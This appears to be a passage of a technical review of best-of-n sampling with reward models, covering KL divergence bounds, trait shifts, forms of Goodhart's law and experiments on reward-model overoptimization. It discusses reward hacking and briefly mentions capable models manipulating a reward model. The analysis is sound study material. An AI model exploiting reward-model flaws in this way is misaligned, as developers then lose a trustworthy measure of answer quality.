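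For other scores, the difference between best-of-n and tilting can be large, especially when a reward model's error is large. If it scores one answer 10 points too high, tilting with β = 1 makes that answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others than its correct score would. Under best-of-n, no error can raise an answer's probability to more than n times what it was in the base model, so the limit is 16 times for best-of-16 and loosens as n grows.

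### When scores and traits are jointly normal

A simple formula for the shift follows if the score and the trait have a joint normal distribution over the base model's answers. In that case the average trait rises in a straight line with the score. Each standard deviation of score goes with ρ × σ units of the trait, where ρ is their correlation and σ is the trait's standard deviation. The rest of the variation in the trait is independent of the score, so selection leaves its average alone. The result is

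shift in the mean = ρ × σ × eₙ

where eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Animal breeders use the same product when they choose parents by one trait and want to know how much another trait differs between those parents and the herd.

The table applies this to answers whose length has a standard deviation of 150 tokens and a correlation of 0.3 with the score.

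| n | Expected maximum eₙ | Extra tokens | √(2 × KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 46 | 1.13 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 79 | 1.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 113 | 2.69 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 146 | 3.44 |

A correlation of 0.3 between score and length is weak, because the score accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in length. Even so, best-of-16 makes answers about 80 tokens longer on average. The lengths of the selected answers still have a standard deviation of about 145 tokens, so a person reading a handful of them would probably not notice the increase. Going from 16 to 1,000 candidates takes more than 60 times as much computation and adds fewer tokens than going from 1 to 16.

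In this jointly normal model, all traits shift in fixed proportions as n grows. If quality has a correlation of 0.6 with the score and length has a correlation of 0.3, then at every n quality rises by twice as many of its own standard deviations as length does. A true objective that is positively correlated with the score keeps improving as n grows, but more and more slowly. So if researchers see quality fall despite a positive correlation, quality and score cannot be jointly normal.

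The formula doesn't require reward scores to be normally distributed. Best-of-n uses only the scores' ranks, so replacing each score with the standard normal value at the same percentile doesn't change which answer wins. The formula holds if the trait's average rises in a straight line with this new score. A developer can check this by plotting the trait against the new score, though the plot will have few points at the highest scores, where the winners come from when n is large.

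### A ceiling for rare traits

Best-of-n can only return something the model has drawn. If a trait appears in a share p of the base model's answers to a prompt, the chance that at least one of n candidates has it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The probability that the best-of-n winner has a trait can't exceed the probability that at least one of the n answers has it. The two are equal only when every answer with the trait outscores every answer without it.

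For a trait found in one answer in a thousand, the ceiling is 1.6 per cent at n = 16, 9.5 per cent at n = 100 and 63 per cent at n = 1,000. When n × p is small, the ceiling is close to n × p, which matches the maximum fitness of n. A fault that occurs once in a million answers can therefore become at most about a hundred times as common under best-of-100. A service that answers a million prompts a day could go from one such fault a day to about a hundred.

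The same ceiling applies to traits developers want. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, best-of-16 will solve it at most 15 per cent of the time, even with a perfect verifier.

As with the covariance, these calculations need a separate base rate for each prompt. Suppose a trait has an overall rate of 1 per cent because the model always shows it on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest. Best-of-n then can't change the trait's frequency, but if we used the average rate in the formula, we would wrongly conclude that it could rise to 15 per cent at n = 16.

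Best-of-n can also change the share of a common trait only by a limited amount. By Mroueh's formula, the total variation, or the largest possible change in the probability of any event, is 0.78 at n = 16. So the share of answers with any given trait can rise or fall by at most 78 percentage points, and it rises that much only if the trait appears in all the answers scoring above the 83rd percentile and in no others.

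### Why best-of-n gains nearly as much score as possible

For any given KL divergence from the base model, exactly one distribution over answers has the highest average score. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves this and shows that the distribution is an exponential tilt of the base model by the score. Best-of-n usually isn't such a tilt, so its average score must be somewhat lower at the same KL divergence.

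When scores are normally distributed, tilting raises the average score by √(2 × KL) standard deviations, as shown in the last column of the table above. Best-of-n achieves 91 per cent of that gain at n = 4 and 94 per cent at n = 1,000. Mroueh proves that no method can exceed the √(2 × KL) limit if the tails of the base model's score distribution are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that earlier experiments on both best-of-n and reinforcement learning found score gains proportional to the square root of the KL divergence. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n by an exponential tilt with a strength of roughly √(2 log n) divided by the standard deviation of the score.

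Gui and colleagues instead measure success by win rate, which suits reward models trained on comparisons. The best possible distribution is then a tilt by the percentile u, with fitness proportional to e^(cu) for some constant c. The gap between this optimum and best-of-n is largest at n = 2, where their formulas give win rates of 67.6 and 66.7 per cent at the same divergence. The gap is small because best-of-n tilts by ln u, which is nearly equal to u − 1 when u is close to one. The two tilts therefore favour high-ranking answers in almost the same way, and most winners rank high.

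Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with a procedure that keeps drawing answers until one passes a fixed score threshold. At the same divergence as best-of-16, this procedure has a win rate of 92.0 per cent, against 94.1 for best-of-16. It gives equal fitness to every answer above the threshold, including those that only just pass. But it needs only about six draws on average, so a developer who cares more about computation than about staying close to the base model might prefer it.

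Yang and colleagues prove a more general result for long outputs: when n grows exponentially with the number of tokens, the divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimal tilt shrinks to zero. Their proof assumes that the model chooses each token independently of the others and that the score is a sum over tokens. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to models in which each token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, with scores that add up over neighbouring pieces of text. Both settings are far simpler than a real language model scored by a real reward model. Yang and colleagues also compared best-of-n with the optimal tilt numerically on random distributions over more than 1,000 outputs, and the divergence never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000.

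All of these results concern the score that best-of-n maximizes. Aminian and colleagues stress that earlier analyses of this kind assumed that the proxy score matched the true objective. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, allow the two to differ. They show that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the best possible win rate under the true objective if the proxy usually agrees with it about which of two typical answers is better. Earlier work by Huang and colleagues found best-of-n suboptimal, but it judged methods by their average true reward and reward models by their squared error. Sriraman and Block argue that squared error is a poor test because multiplying every score by ten changes the error but not which answer best-of-n picks. They agree with Huang and colleagues that too large an n can do harm.

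### Why equal divergence can mean different side effects

Two best-of-16 procedures can use the same base model but different reward models, one whose score has a correlation of 0.3 with length and one with a correlation of −0.3. Both procedures have a KL divergence of 1.84 nats from the base model and a win rate of 94.1 per cent by their own scores. If score and length are jointly normal and length has a standard deviation of 150 tokens, the first procedure makes answers about 80 tokens longer on average and the second about 80 tokens shorter. The KL divergence does limit the shift, since 1.84 nats allow the mean length to change by at most 287 tokens.

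Methods other than best-of-n can also change traits unrelated to the score. The KL divergence between two distributions over answers is the sum of two parts. One comes from changes in how often each score occurs, and the other from changes in the relative frequencies of answers with the same score. In best-of-n the second part is zero, because it doesn't favor any answer over another with the same score. If a trait is independent of the score, best-of-n therefore leaves its frequency unchanged. Training may not, since an update that raises the score may also alter the style of equally scored answers.

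Gui and colleagues observed something like this when they trained versions of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model for dialogue and for summarization. One version learned to imitate best-of-8, and others used two standard methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. When the standard methods had win rates comparable to the imitation's, their answers were in some cases nearly twice as long on average as the original model's. The estimated KL divergence didn't reflect these differences in length, which may be partly because KL is very hard to estimate from a limited number of samples, as Gui and colleagues note. For best-of-n itself, they found a high win rate with little change in length. That result is for one reward model and one trait, and a reward model whose scores correlated more strongly with length would have lengthened the answers more at the same n.

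## When does selecting on a score lower what it was meant to raise?

The true objective, or quality, is also a trait, so the identities for best-of-n apply to it. As n grows, the average quality of the selected answers rises as long as quality has a positive covariance with the logarithm of the score percentile among those answers. Once that covariance turns negative, average quality falls even though the score keeps rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. Whether quality eventually declines under best-of-n depends on the kind of errors in the score.

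### Quality plus independent noise

Suppose the score s is the quality v plus an error x, both are normally distributed, and the error is independent of quality. The covariance of quality with the score is then just Var(v), because the error adds nothing to it, and the variance of the score is Var(v) + Var(x). Average quality rises in a straight line with the score, as for any jointly normal trait, and the slope is the covariance divided by the score's variance:

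gain in quality = gain in score × Var(v) / (Var(v) + Var(x))

Gao, Schulman and Hilton prove the identity behind this formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). If quality and error have equal variance, half of every gain in score is a gain in quality. At n = 16, the winner's score is on average 2.5 standard deviations of quality above the mean, and its quality is 1.25 above. At n = 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3, so the score overstates the winner's quality by more as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes the same growing overestimate in models that control robots.

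Average quality still rises with n, and would even if quality weren't normally distributed. When the error is normal and independent of quality, the slope of average quality against the score equals the variance in quality among answers with that score, divided by the variance of the error, so the slope can't be negative.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. If quality and noise are normally distributed and every score is equally noisy, the correction shrinks all scores towards the mean by the same fraction. This gives a better estimate of the winner's quality but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n returns the same answer. The correction can change the winner only if some answers have noisier scores than others.

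Gao and colleagues point out that if noise of this kind were the only problem, quality would always rise with the score. But in their experiments quality rose and then fell, as it did in tests on school mathematics problems in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). Such a decline needs another explanation, either a different distribution of errors or errors that depend on the answer.

### Rare, very large errors

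Suppose a reward model scores 99 answers in 100 exactly right and gives the remaining one a huge bonus of random size, whatever its quality. If any of the n candidates has a bonus, best-of-n picks the one with the largest bonus, and its quality is no better on average than a random answer's. Otherwise, it picks the best candidate. If quality is normally distributed, selection raises it by an average of 0.99ⁿ × eₙ standard deviations, where eₙ is again the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. The gain peaks at about 1.5 when n is between 20 and 25, and by n = 1,000 it has almost vanished.

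Large scoring errors can undo the gains from selection in this way, but they can push average quality below the base model's only if they depend on quality. An answer's relative fitness never decreases as its score rises, so if the error has the same distribution at every level of quality, better answers have at least as high an expected fitness as worse ones. The covariance between fitness and quality then can't be negative, and by the Price equation neither can the total change in quality.

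Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential decay, as in a power law. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is extreme. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the true goal has, the score and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest scores. If the error is normally distributed, the paper finds only a weak Goodhart effect.

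*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes accepting only answers above a rising score threshold, assuming that error and quality are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stronger sense than usual) and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of accepted answers returns to the base model's average. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

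Both results also apply to best-of-n. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a random draw from the base model's higher-scoring answers, weighted by how often the model writes each one. Best-of-n therefore acts like a threshold at the runner-up's score, which rises with n.

Kwa and colleagues' main result concerns the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. They prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the base model in KL divergence. Suppose one in a million of the base model's answers has a reward above 1,000. A model that gives such answers one time in a hundred, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average reward by about 10 points or more with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. If these rewards come from errors, the model can be no more useful than the base model, which they call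 catastrophic Goodhart.

Best-of-n makes an answer at most n times as likely, so it can't concentrate on rare answers with so little divergence. Raising a one-in-a-million answer to one in a hundred takes about 10,000 candidates and a divergence of 8.2 nats. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that the reward under best-of-n grows at most like (log n)^(1/θ) if its tails shrink at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. This condition covers some heavy tails but not power laws. Where it holds, best-of-n avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart, but quality can still sink back to the base model's average at large n, as it does with the random bonuses.

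To examine the tails of real reward distributions, Kwa and colleagues also scored 16,000 outputs of the chat model Llama 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha. The rewards looked roughly normal. The evidence from random token strings was ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-reward strings, but those they found had modest rewards and were extremely improbable. Light-tailed rewards suggest light-tailed errors, though a sample gives little evidence about answers too rare to appear in it. Light-tailed errors can explain the declines that Gao and colleagues measured only if the errors also depend on quality, which is the explanation Kwa and colleagues favour.

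### Errors that depend on the answer

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which selection goes wrong even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Quality has a standard normal distribution. The score is exact except for middling answers, those with a quality between −1 and 1, which receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Middling answers score above 5 more than 10,000 times as often as good ones do, so strong selection on this score returns mostly middling answers that happened to get large errors.

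Quality can fall much further when high scores indicate poor answers. Suppose average quality rises in step with the score percentile, from 0 at the bottom to 0.95 at the 95th percentile, but the top 5 per cent of answers all score highly because of a flaw in the reward model and have a quality of only 0.2. Quality and percentile still have a correlation of 0.82 across the base model's answers. Best-of-n raises average quality from 0.46 to 0.66 at n = 5, but from n = 20 onwards its answers are worse on average than unselected ones.

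The next table gives the change in average quality from the base model for three kinds of error, in standard deviations of quality. In the first case, error and quality have equal variance.

| n | Normal, independent error | Random huge bonus for 1% | Poor answers in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +0.73 | +0.99 | +0.71 |
| 16 | +1.25 | +1.50 | +0.16 |
| 100 | +1.77 | +0.92 | −0.94 |
| 1,000 | +2.29 | 0.00 | −0.95 |

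The gains are similar at n = 4, so a developer who tested only small values of n could easily prefer the scorer that does worst at larger n.

Khalaf and colleagues built a case like the last column from 60,000 answers to a single prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy score except among the highest-scoring answers, where they made it fall as the proxy score rose. Average true reward under best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased.

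A reward model may pick up this kind of flaw from its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of data in which longer answers are always better. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher, and selection then favours answers longer than any in the data, even though the extra length no longer helps. Suppose a base model's answers have a mean length of 250 tokens and a standard deviation of 100, quality is highest at 400 tokens, and the scorer always ranks longer answers higher. If lengths are normally distributed, the selected answer's average length passes 400 tokens at n = 10 and reaches 500 at n = 100.

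### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can go wrong.

- **Regressional.** Selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. Independent noise does this, and they consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.
- **Extremal.** Selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. Either the proxy was too simple a model from the start, or the relationship itself changes, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was designed for.
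- **Causal.** Someone intervenes on the proxy or its causes and so breaks its connection with the goal, like a teacher who raises test scores by changing the grades.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent with different goals exploits the choice of proxy.

Independent noise that follows a bell curve is a regressional effect and can't make quality fall. The top 5 per cent of poor answers and the overlong answers are extremal effects. Rare, huge errors don't fit neatly into either category, because they are independent noise but still reverse the relationship between score and quality at the top. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to account for most of the decline in their experiments.

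By Manheim and Garrabrant's definitions, the causal form requires an intervention, so best-of-n can't cause it alone, because it only selects among finished answers. A developer would be intervening if they noticed that a reward model scores long answers highly and then instructed the language model to write at least 500 words. Gao and colleagues use "causal" more loosely. In their example, informative answers tend to be long, the reward model learns to reward length, and selection gives longer answers that are no better. At first, though, choosing long answers with best-of-n raises average quality, because the base model's long answers really are more informative. The gain runs out when the remaining differences in length no longer reflect differences in information. Gao and colleagues expect this to look much like the regressional form.

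*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes its models as too weak to manipulate a reward model, so its experiments were not expected to show the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. The paper warns that its results might not hold for models capable of doing so.

### How often can quality change direction?

If quality can change direction only once as n grows, a developer who has seen it rise and then fall knows that still larger values of n will not help. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem to this effect. It applies to any family of selection rules, ordered by strength, that meets these conditions:

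1. Making the rule stronger always raises the probability of a higher-scoring answer relative to a lower-scoring one.
2. The rate at which an answer's log-probability changes with the strength of selection increases with its score.
3. The true reward is bounded and never negative.

They also assume that no two answers have the same score, so that percentiles can replace scores. Best-of-n meets the first two conditions. The theorem says that average true reward then either moves in one direction or has exactly one turning point, which allows four patterns as n grows:

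- steady improvement,
- a rise followed by a fall, which they call reward hacking,
- a fall followed by a rise, which they call reward grokking,
- a decline from the start.

The theorem's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", is stronger than its content, since steady improvement is one of the four patterns.

As stated, the theorem is also too general. Suppose the true reward is 1 for answers between the 50th and 90th score percentiles and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The average under best-of-n is

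0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ

The curve rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 45 and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 1,000. It turns twice even though the reward meets the third condition. The proof relies on a theorem about how often an average can change sign. That theorem requires a fixed function, but the proof applies it to one that changes with n.

The conclusion does hold if average quality, as a function of score percentile, itself turns only once. Let g(u) be the average quality at percentile u, and assume it is smooth. Integrating by parts and then differentiating gives

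rate of change of average quality with n = integral from 0 to 1 of g′(u) × (−ln u) × uⁿ

Suppose g rises up to a percentile c and falls above it. Dividing the integral by cⁿ replaces uⁿ with (u/c)ⁿ without changing the integral's sign. As n grows, this factor shrinks below c, where the contributions are positive, and grows above c, where they are negative. The total can therefore change sign at most once, from positive to negative. If g falls and then rises, the same argument applies with the signs reversed.

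Khalaf and colleagues distinguish the four patterns by the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest percentiles. The slope at the highest percentiles determines what happens at very large n. But whether a second candidate helps depends on the covariance between true reward and percentile over all the base model's answers, not just the worst ones. Even if the true reward changes direction only once for each prompt as n grows, it may do so at a different n for each, so the average over many prompts can change direction several times.

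### Is best-of-n the best use of an imperfect score?

Another way of using a flawed score might lose less quality to its errors than best-of-n does. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n with the best guarantee possible for any method that can only sample answers from the base model, see their probabilities and score them. It measures success by regret, the average true reward of a good comparison distribution over answers minus that of the answers the method returns. The paper's bounds on regret depend on two quantities.

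- Coverage, C, measures how well the base model represents the comparison distribution. For each answer, divide its probability under the comparison distribution by its probability under the base model, then average this ratio over the comparison distribution. If that distribution consists of the best quarter of the base model's answers, C is 4.
- Reward-model error, ε, is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the base model's answers.

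Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the rewards, their upper bound for best-of-n is

regret ≲ C/n + √n × ε

The first term falls as n grows because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The second term comes from selecting for errors. The average error among winners equals the average of relative fitness times error over the base model's answers. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this average by the root-mean-square relative fitness times ε. Relative fitness averages one and never exceeds n, so its root-mean-square is at most √n.

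A reward model can have a small ε and still be badly wrong about rare answers. If it overrates one answer in 10,000 by a full point and scores the rest correctly, ε is only 0.01. Best-of-10,000 has a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one overrated answer.

The two terms balance when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about C^(1/3) × ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no value of n lets best-of-n improve on ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a regret below √C × ε/4, and they give a more complicated algorithm that reaches this limit up to a constant factor. If ε is 0.001 and we ignore C and constants, best-of-n could have a regret of 0.01 where 0.001 is possible. The gap largely disappears when the comparison distribution doesn't make any answer much more likely than the base model does, for example when it is the best quarter of the base model's answers.

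Sriraman and Block replied in March 2026 with an analysis that measures success by win rate against the base model under the true objective. They measure the reward model's error by δ, the share of random pairs of base-model answers that it ranks differently from the true objective, with ties counting half. Again leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound is

win-rate regret ≲ n × δ + E

where E is the part of the comparison distribution's probability that exceeds roughly n times the base model's. They also prove that no method which only samples and scores can guarantee a better result by more than a logarithmic factor. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n is therefore close to optimal by this measure. Block is an author of both papers.

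The results are compatible because they concern different measures of success. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower bound relies on rare answers with high rewards, which hardly affect the win rate. Suppose most answers have true rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, but one in a thousand has a reward of 10. Returning such an answer a tenth of the time, and an ordinary answer otherwise, raises the average reward from 0.51 to 1.45. The win rate rises only from 50 to 55 per cent, because a win counts the same whatever its margin. A method that misses these rare answers therefore has a large regret in average reward but a small one in win rate. Sriraman and Block also show that a small δ doesn't guarantee a small regret in average reward.

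If the true reward is only right or wrong, as in a math problem with a known answer, average reward and win rate are equivalent, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is essentially optimal in both analyses. For conversation or creative writing, Sriraman and Block make a good case for win rate, since people usually judge such answers by comparing them. But win rate counts a dangerous answer and a slightly clumsy one as the same loss, so average reward is the better measure where rare failures do serious harm.

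Both bounds contain a term that grows with n. In the example with poor answers in the top 5 per cent, the reward model ranks 92 per cent of random pairs correctly if every answer has exactly the average quality for its percentile, so δ is about 0.08. The term n × δ passes 1 at n = 14, after which the simplified bound gives no guarantee. Choosing n well requires knowing how large the errors are, but Huang and colleagues warn that in practice it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for an individual prompt.

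## Do measured overoptimization curves fit these predictions?

To test these predictions, researchers need to know the true quality of the answers that best-of-n returns, at many values of n and over many prompts. Human judgements on that scale are expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced human annotators with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true quality. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then measured how the gold score changed as best-of-n selected for the proxy score.

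### The experiment and its formula

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. In most tests the base model was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. It generated pairs of answers to a broad range of instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score always counted as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 for training the proxies and 10,000 for checking them.

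Let R be the average gold score under best-of-n, measured from the base model's average, and let d be the square root of the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the curves followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Multiplied out, this is α × √KL − β × KL. For large n the divergence is about log n − 1, so the second term costs the same amount, β, each time n grows by a factor of about 2.7, while the gains from the first term keep shrinking. The slope, α − 2βd, reaches zero at

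d = α / (2β)

and the gold score there is α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The score returns to the base model's level at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak.

With invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, with a gain of 1. The gain is 0.90 at n = 16 and 0.95 at n = 1,000. It falls to 0.66 at n = 60,000 and would reach zero only at about 24 million candidates. Such a curve is so flat near its peak that a developer could miss the best n by a factor of ten and lose little of the gain.

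Gao and colleagues chose this formula after trying several on data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results accurately. They call this a true advance prediction. The formula uses d, which increased only 30 per cent, from 2.4 to 3.2, while n increased 60-fold, so the extrapolation in d was modest.

### How much of the curve does the normal model explain?

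If gold and proxy scores are jointly normal among the answers to a prompt, best-of-n raises the gold score by ρ × σ × eₙ, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores, σ is the gold score's standard deviation, and eₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. Whether this gain is linear in d depends on the ratio of eₙ to d, which the third column of the table shows. The last two columns show the same ratio for two other distributions, with the expected maximum of n draws again measured in standard deviations.

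| n | d | Normal | Evenly spread | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 | 1.28 | 1.31 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.29 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.13 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.32 | 0.89 | 2.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.33 | 0.71 | 2.67 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.35 | 0.55 | 3.35 |

The normal ratio stays near 1.3, so a jointly normal gold score would rise almost in a straight line with d, at a slope of about 1.3 × ρ × σ. This explains the α term, but only after the fact, since Gao and colleagues found their formula by fitting data. The ratio also rises slowly, so the best-fitting β for jointly normal scores would be slightly below zero. A clearly positive β therefore reflects a departure from joint normality.

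One simple departure gives nearly the right shape. Let z be the standard normal value at an answer's proxy percentile, and suppose the average gold score at z is

a × z − c × (z² − 1)

with a and c both positive, so that it rises and then falls. Best-of-n then changes the gold score by a × eₙ minus c times the amount by which the winners' average z² exceeds one. Between n = 16 and n = 1,000 that excess is 1.3 to 1.6 times d², so the curve is close to Gao and colleagues' formula, with α about 1.3 × a and β about 1.5 × c. For the invented coefficients above, the average gold score would peak at the 99th percentile of the proxy score. A peak at 150 candidates could thus come from a reward model that is useful over most of its range but ranks the top 1 per cent of answers roughly backwards. Other shapes would fit too, because the curve shows only averages over many percentiles.

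The proxy scores fit the predictions less well. If they were normal within each prompt, they should also rise almost in a straight line with d, but Gao and colleagues found that they rose in a slightly concave curve that a straight line fitted poorly. Averaging over prompts can't explain the bend, because every prompt with normal scores would contribute its own standard deviation times eₙ. The scores must have had a somewhat shorter upper tail than a normal distribution, though a much longer one than evenly spread scores would have. At larger d the proxy curves looked roughly straight again, which suggests that the scores departed from normal more at moderately high values than at the extreme top.

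This bend doesn't explain the fall in the gold score, because best-of-n uses only the proxy's ranking. And when Gao and colleagues fitted the same formula to the proxy scores, they got much smaller values of β than for the gold scores.

However, the distribution of gold scores can also contribute to β. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, plotted a newer gold model's scores for 8,192 answers to each of four prompts. All four distributions had a longer tail on the low side. With scores like these, even a perfect proxy could produce a concave gold curve and a positive β, because there are few outstanding answers left to find, but it could never make the gold score fall. A positive β is therefore weaker evidence of overoptimization than an observed decline in the gold score.

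### Larger reward models, more data, larger base models

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so selection on their scores could go further before the gold score fell. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that larger reward models are more robust on unfamiliar answers. They fitted these trends after collecting the data, and the trends hold for one family of models.

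More training data also gave higher gold scores and less decline, but α and β didn't follow as clean a pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, while using 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to selection, whatever their size and training data, but found only weak evidence for this. A later experiment in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) counts against it. Its five proxies differed only in their random seeds. The one with the highest held-out error showed no decline under best-of-n, while others with lower errors showed one. This is plausible under the theory, because held-out error averages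 over typical pairs of answers, while the result at large n depends on how the proxy ranks the few answers at the top.

Gao and colleagues compared base models of only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger one started with better answers and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. They had expected a more capable model to exploit the proxy's flaws sooner. A smaller spread of gold scores among the larger model's answers would explain the smaller gain, since every shift is proportional to the trait's spread, but it wouldn't move the peak.

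### The comparison with reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also trained the base model against the same proxies with reinforcement learning, and found a different formula:

R = d × (α − β × log d)

The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the researchers tried fitted or extrapolated worse. They chose it after seeing all the data, so its success is weaker evidence than that of the best-of-n formula, which they chose before seeing the data that tested it.

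Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the gold score and then to lower it again, probably in part because training also changes traits unrelated to the score. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. At first reinforcement learning needed a larger gain in proxy score for the same gain in gold score, but its gold score reached a higher peak. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

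The two formulas may be hard to tell apart in other data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model, measuring quality by GPT-4-judged win rates. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n, did about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula.

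### Replications with other gold models

Other groups have reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) did so for reinforcement learning, with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. For best-of-n, the results have depended heavily on how researchers trained the proxy.

Coste and colleagues generated answers with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and scored them with proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and an existing 7-billion-parameter gold model trained on human preferences. They tested best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. When the proxies learned from error-free labels, a decline in gold score was hard to find within this range. The decline became clear when they reversed a random 25 per cent of the labels, about as often as human annotators disagree with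 one another. With these noisy labels, selecting by the average score of five proxies still led to a decline, but selecting by the lowest of the five scores did not.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, gave a similar result. In its best-of-n tests, win rates kept rising with n when the training labels had no added noise. The lowest tested noise level that produced a decline was 25 per cent, while 17.5 per cent did not produce one.

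This doesn't contradict the theory. Normally distributed noise can't make quality fall if it is independent of quality, but that result applies to noise in the scores, not in the labels. A reward model trained on wrong labels can learn wrong associations, which it then applies to every answer with the relevant features. Quality can also decline without label noise. Gao and colleagues saw a decline with error-free labels, though they searched up to five times as many candidates as Coste and colleagues.

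Khalaf and colleagues reused Coste and colleagues' answers and gold scores, with 12,600 answers to each prompt, so their experiment isn't an independent test of the base model or the gold model. They varied the proxy by training 44-million-parameter models on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with and without 25 per cent label noise, and repeated each combination with four random seeds. Declines were more pronounced with noise and with less data, but some appeared without noise.

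With some proxies, the gold score fell from the second candidate onwards instead of rising first. Others produced reward grokking, in which the gold score fell or stayed flat until n was large, then rose suddenly. Gao and colleagues' formula can describe such curves if the coefficients may be negative. A negative α with a positive β gives a steady fall, and two negative coefficients give a fall followed by a rise. But the usual interpretation, that α is the useful part of the signal and β the harm from optimizing it too far, then no longer applies. The late rise remains unexplained, though a proxy would produce it if it misranked high-scoring answers but gave its very highest scores to good ones.

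Aouad and colleagues worked with the largest gold model of the group, at 70 billion parameters. They asked how far selection can usefully go when a proxy has learned from M comparisons. In their model, gold rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. They prove that

gain in gold reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

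The KL part is the familiar limit on how far selection can raise a normally distributed score. The other part reflects the limited information in the data. Once KL exceeds log(1 + 2pM), more selection can't raise the limit.

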